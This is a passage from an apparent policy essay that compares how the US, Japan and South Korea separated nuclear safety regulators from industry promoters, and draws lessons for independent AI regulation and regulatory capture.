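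Burnham's new AI committee could make up for some of what the old council lacked. It is the first in the series whose stated purpose includes safety, and he has a safety institute in his own office that can advise it on risks. The committee must also "unlock the opportunities of AI", so the same chair will weigh both goals. If ministers follow precedent, the public will not learn how often the committee meets or which goal it puts first when the two conflict.

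## Nuclear power: separating the safety regulator from the promoter

Britain now has its AI safety institute and its AI growth taskforce in the same office. Nuclear power has the longest record of the opposite arrangement, in which one body regulates safety and another promotes the industry. The United States separated the two roles in 1975, South Korea in 2011 and Japan in 2012. All three had previously combined them, so their records before and after the split can be compared.

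### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from radiation. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, these duties were "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The AEC put weapons and promotion first, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, and the public gradually lost confidence in its safety programme.

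The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that split the Atomic Energy Commission, compared the agency's spending on developing civilian reactors with its spending on regulating them. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and counts plants that companies had only ordered or announced.

| Fiscal year | Development and regulation | Regulation alone | Regulation's share | Nuclear plants |
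|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 239 | 9 | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1973 | 335 | 45 | 13.4% | 194 |
| 1975 (proposed) | 506 | 68 | 13.4% | 297 |

The AEC had responded somewhat to its critics by more than tripling regulation's share in four years, but development still received over six times as much. The regulators had one laboratory, worth less than $5 million, in an agency with $9.7 billion of technical facilities. The managers of safety research worked on the development side.

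The safety reform that split the AEC passed Congress as part of a president's industrial programme, and concern about safety might not have been enough on its own. In November 1973, during the oil crisis, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new energy research agency to make the country self-sufficient. The AEC's laboratories were to form its core, which left the regulators without a parent agency. Nixon's bill would have kept the regulatory division as it was and renamed what was left of the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission. The Senate committee described the separation of regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose" of the reorganisation.

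The committee thought a new name was not enough, so it gave the regulator its own research staff and guaranteed it access to the promoter's laboratories and information. It also required companies to report defects promptly, and the regulator to report abnormal events to the public. Gerald Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The promotional work went to the energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

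### The old outlook in a new agency

The NRC had existed for four years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. In October, the commission reported that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices and some of its senior officials, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

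When a fault could affect several plants, NRC officials labelled it "generic", and a new plant could then get its licence before anyone had solved the problem. The Kemeny commission thought the label could be a convenient way to postpone a difficult decision. The reactor that failed had received its operating licence 13 months before the accident, with safety questions still open. The commission also criticized the NRC for being slow to apply new standards to older plants and for seldom using its limited power to fine.

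The most likely explanation is that the NRC had taken nearly all its staff from the AEC. Congress had changed their employer and legal duties, but they kept their working methods. Some of the other faults had little to do with promotion and could have occurred at a regulator with no conflict of interest. The inspectors' manual was so long that many of them did not understand what they were supposed to do, and the NRC paid more attention to equipment than to the people operating it.

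Kemeny's group also doubted that five commissioners deciding jointly could manage an emergency, and recommended a single administrator. Carter kept the five but in 1980 gave their chairman emergency powers. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the NRC's first five years in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: More Aggressive Leadership Needed*. Both reviews called for stronger leadership within the regulator, and neither proposed putting the president in charge of nuclear safety.

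### Japan's regulator in the industry ministry

Before 2012 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Parliament appointed an independent inquiry, which interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tepco.

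The inquiry had detailed evidence of this collusion:

- NISA told the operators that they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this advice. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get the documents.
- NISA required operators to check their plants against the earthquake guidelines of 2006. Tepco moved its own deadline from June 2009 to January 2016 without asking, and by March 2011 it had not reinforced any of the three reactors that melted down.
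- Both NISA and Tepco had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power at the plant. NISA gave no specific instructions and published nothing about its assessment.

The inquiry attributed the capture of the regulators partly to their lack of expertise. Officials who understand a reactor less well than its owner tend to ask the owner what the rule should be. Moving NISA to another ministry would not have fixed this. The inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and insularity. That explanation is harder to accept because Kemeny's group had found a milder version of the same deference in Pennsylvania.

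Japan had already accepted an international duty to separate the two functions. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, requires each country to effectively separate the functions of its regulator from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Countries must also give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Japan joined in 1995 but still put NISA in the industry ministry when it created the agency in 2001. The article does not mention separate ministries and has no penalty. Countries check on each other by submitting reports and answering questions at review meetings.

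The parliamentary inquiry called for stricter separation, with a regulator independent of the operators, the promoting bodies and politics that would publish minutes of its meetings with all three. It also wanted parliament to choose the commissioners, and it wanted to ban staff from returning to the ministries they had come from. Japan opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions.

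### The prime minister at Fukushima

The accident also tested the argument that only a leader can respond quickly enough in an emergency. Naoto Kan, the prime minister, had the authority to command every ministry involved. According to the inquiry, his office did not declare an emergency promptly and then bypassed the planned chain of command by contacting Tepco's headquarters and the plant directly. Kan flew to the plant the next morning to direct the workers, which took up the time of people trying to cool the reactors and confused them about whose orders to follow. Tepco's headquarters began to pass on the wishes of the prime minister's office when it should have been helping its engineers.

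Kan intervened partly because NISA, which should have led the response, could not cope, and because Tepco did not explain why it was taking so long to release pressure from the first reactor. The inquiry thought an open explanation might have prevented the distrust. It found no sign that Tepco had decided on a complete withdrawal, which casts doubt on the common claim that Kan stopped the company from abandoning the plant. That claim would have been a strong argument for having a leader in command.

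The Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident concluded that public safety should not depend on the "capability and judgement of the prime minister of any given time". It proposed making the operator responsible for what happens inside the plant, and national and local government responsible for protecting people outside it. When parliament reformed the law, it kept the prime minister at the head of the emergency headquarters but barred the prime minister from giving the new nuclear regulator instructions on technical judgements about a plant's safety. A government could divide responsibilities in an AI emergency in the same way, with the prime minister mobilising the police, hospitals and diplomats while specialists decide whether a model is safe to switch back on.

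Japan's independent nuclear regulator did not improve crisis organisation at the top of government. The International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) describes the response to Covid-19 as a reminder that the prime minister's office still lacked an effective command structure. Supporters of leader-chaired councils could fairly say that this is the gap they want to fill.

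### South Korea's commission changes masters

South Korea's science ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power until October 2011, when the government set up the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission under the president. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commission took over two expert institutes from the ministry. The law exempted the commission from the prime minister's general power to overrule ministries.

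This arrangement lasted less than 18 months. In January 2013 the transition team of Park Geun-hye, the president-elect, proposed moving the commission into a new ministry for science and information technology. According to The Korea Times' *Belittling nuclear safety* (2013), the team argued that the commission was so isolated from the rest of government that few officials would want to work there, and that it had been inefficient at monitoring and enforcement. The newspaper called both reasons "equally egregious".

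The second complaint had some basis. Malfunctions had shut down South Korean reactors seven times in 2012. That November, the public learned that the operator had unwittingly installed parts with forged quality certificates. But weak enforcement was an odd reason to return the commission to the kind of ministry it had just left. Lawmakers from both main parties objected, and The Korea Herald reported that they were considering the Prime Minister's Office, the environment ministry and the public administration ministry instead. In March 2013 parliament placed the commission under the prime minister. South Korea's president appoints the prime minister, so this was still a demotion, but a smaller one than Park's team had proposed.

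The commission's legal duty to "maintain independence and impartiality" did not change with the move. It appears both in the version of the law that placed the commission under the president, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute publishes as the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of the Nuclear Safety and Security*, and in the amended text that the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission publishes. Taiwan planned a similar merger of its regulator with a science ministry at about the same time, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Reducing independence*. In 2023 it created an independent Nuclear Safety Commission instead.

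Later critics of the South Korean commission objected instead to the influence of President Moon Jae-in's policy of phasing out nuclear power. Lee Jun-hyung reported in *Internal Criticism within Wonanwi over 'Independence Controversy'* that people inside the commission complained that appointments had followed this policy at the expense of expertise. The commission effectively conceded the point at a parliamentary seminar in 2022, as Lee reported in *NSSC Acknowledges 'Independence Controversy'*, and argued that it should be placed back under the president. Yoon Suk Yeol, who strongly supported nuclear power, was about to take office as president.

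The newspaper sympathized with the industry, since it ran the article in a series called "Collapsed Nuclear Ecosystem". Even so, the complaint is plausible, and it shows a kind of capture that separating the regulator from the industry ministry cannot prevent. If a president chooses the commissioners, the regulator can become too strict or too lenient depending on the president's energy policy. Moving the regulator closer to the president would not obviously help.

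### Trump's order to the NRC

A US president can change a lot without merging the two agencies again. In May 2025 Donald Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He wanted to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, partly to supply energy-intensive industries such as AI. He ordered that the commission's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He also told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, cut staff, reconsider its radiation limits and rewrite its rules.

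Legal Planet's *Trump Goes Nuclear* (2025) objected that this brought back the conflict of interest that had led Congress to split the AEC. Trump's answer was that Congress had changed its mind. The order cites a 2024 law, which Joe Biden signed, that tells the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. But the order goes further than that law, because it gives the regulator the task of facilitating the industry as well as avoiding needless obstruction.

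In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A year later the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that presidents can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

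Congress still has some means of protecting a regulator. The research service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or enough votes that at least one must come from the minority party. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees. Because these measures work mainly by stopping an agency from acting, they would make it harder for a president to push through weaker rules, but they could also keep an AI regulator from issuing any rules.

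By September 2026 the NRC was revising 47 regulations through 27 rulemakings, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Its signatories, the senior Democrats Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, supported efficiency but asked how the NRC had assessed the combined effect of these changes on safety. They were particularly concerned about a proposal to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". They also asked for every formal objection that NRC staff had filed. Acharya (2026) reported in *'Independence does not mean isolation'* that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended its autonomy while arguing that the growing demand for electricity requires faster licensing.

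The order's first major reactor rule, issued in October, is milder than its critics feared. Applicants may now support a licence application with test data from reactor projects of the energy and defence departments, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must identify any differences between the test reactor and their own, and the NRC still makes its own safety evaluation. Ignoring useful data would be wasteful, but some of it will come from the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional role. The 1974 Senate committee gave the regulator a research staff so that it would not have to depend on the promoters' evidence.

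### How far the lesson carries to AI

Nuclear plants are easier to license than AI models. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors, at 81 sites, that companies later completed. Each took years to build and then stayed in one place. AI developers release new models every few months, and anyone can copy or modify a model whose weights are public. Trump's 18-month limit for reactors was meant to speed up licensing, but a regulator that took 18 months to review an AI model would often be judging one its developer had already replaced.

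The difference is smaller for frontier AI, because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. A regulator could license or inspect those companies and their safety procedures rather than every version of every model. The history of the NRC supports this approach. The Kemeny Commission criticised the agency for concentrating on licences and paying too little attention to how companies ran their plants afterwards.

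Regulators' lack of expertise is probably a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. Engineers knew in principle how a tsunami could destroy a reactor's cooling, but NISA was still captured because it knew less than Tepco. Nobody can yet prove that a powerful AI model is safe, and the people who understand these models best mostly work for the companies that sell them. An independent AI regulator that relied on developers to explain their own risks could be captured in the same way. Britain's institute is better placed to avoid this, but it lacks a legal right of access like the NRC's, which Congress extended to the promoters' laboratories.

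Separation does not solve the coordination problem either. The NRC oversees one industry with a fairly narrow range of risks, whereas AI falls under many ministries. A new AI regulator would have to agree with the health ministry, for instance, on who is responsible for a medical chatbot. A council of ministers could settle such questions without needing the power to decide whether a particular model passes a safety test, just as Japan's prime minister does not need to decide whether a reactor is safe.

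### What separation achieved and what it did not

Japan provides the clearest evidence that a separate regulator behaves differently. NISA let Tepco postpone its earthquake checks by more than six years. The new authority barred Tepco from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards, and it made the decision even though the government wanted more nuclear power.

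The authority has also given way. In February 2023 it accepted a government plan that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years, and the limit on operating life moved from its own law to one that the industry ministry administers. Some of its staff had met privately with the ministry about the change before the commissioners discussed it in public. The vote was four to one. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new safety finding justified the change, an objection the public would probably never have heard under NISA.

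The US NRC (2014) wrote on its blog that separation had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight", though it was judging its own work. No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. But the industry also set up its own inspection institute that year, and the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid another accident, so the NRC is not solely responsible for that record.

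Critics blame separation for stopping the industry's growth. In his order, Trump notes that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. However, companies were already cancelling plants in the NRC's first five years, and the AEC's forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1974 it expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, roughly ten times as many as the country ended up with. A body that promotes an industry is likely to overestimate its growth, and a government that relies on such forecasts may see every delay as a huge loss.

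The NRC has lasted through nine changes of president and, as Wellock and Boyle recount, an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s. South Korea's commission survived its transfer to the prime minister and several changes of governing party. No AI council chaired by a president or prime minister has a comparable record. But in all three countries the president or prime minister still chooses the regulator's leaders, and the US president can now probably dismiss them too.
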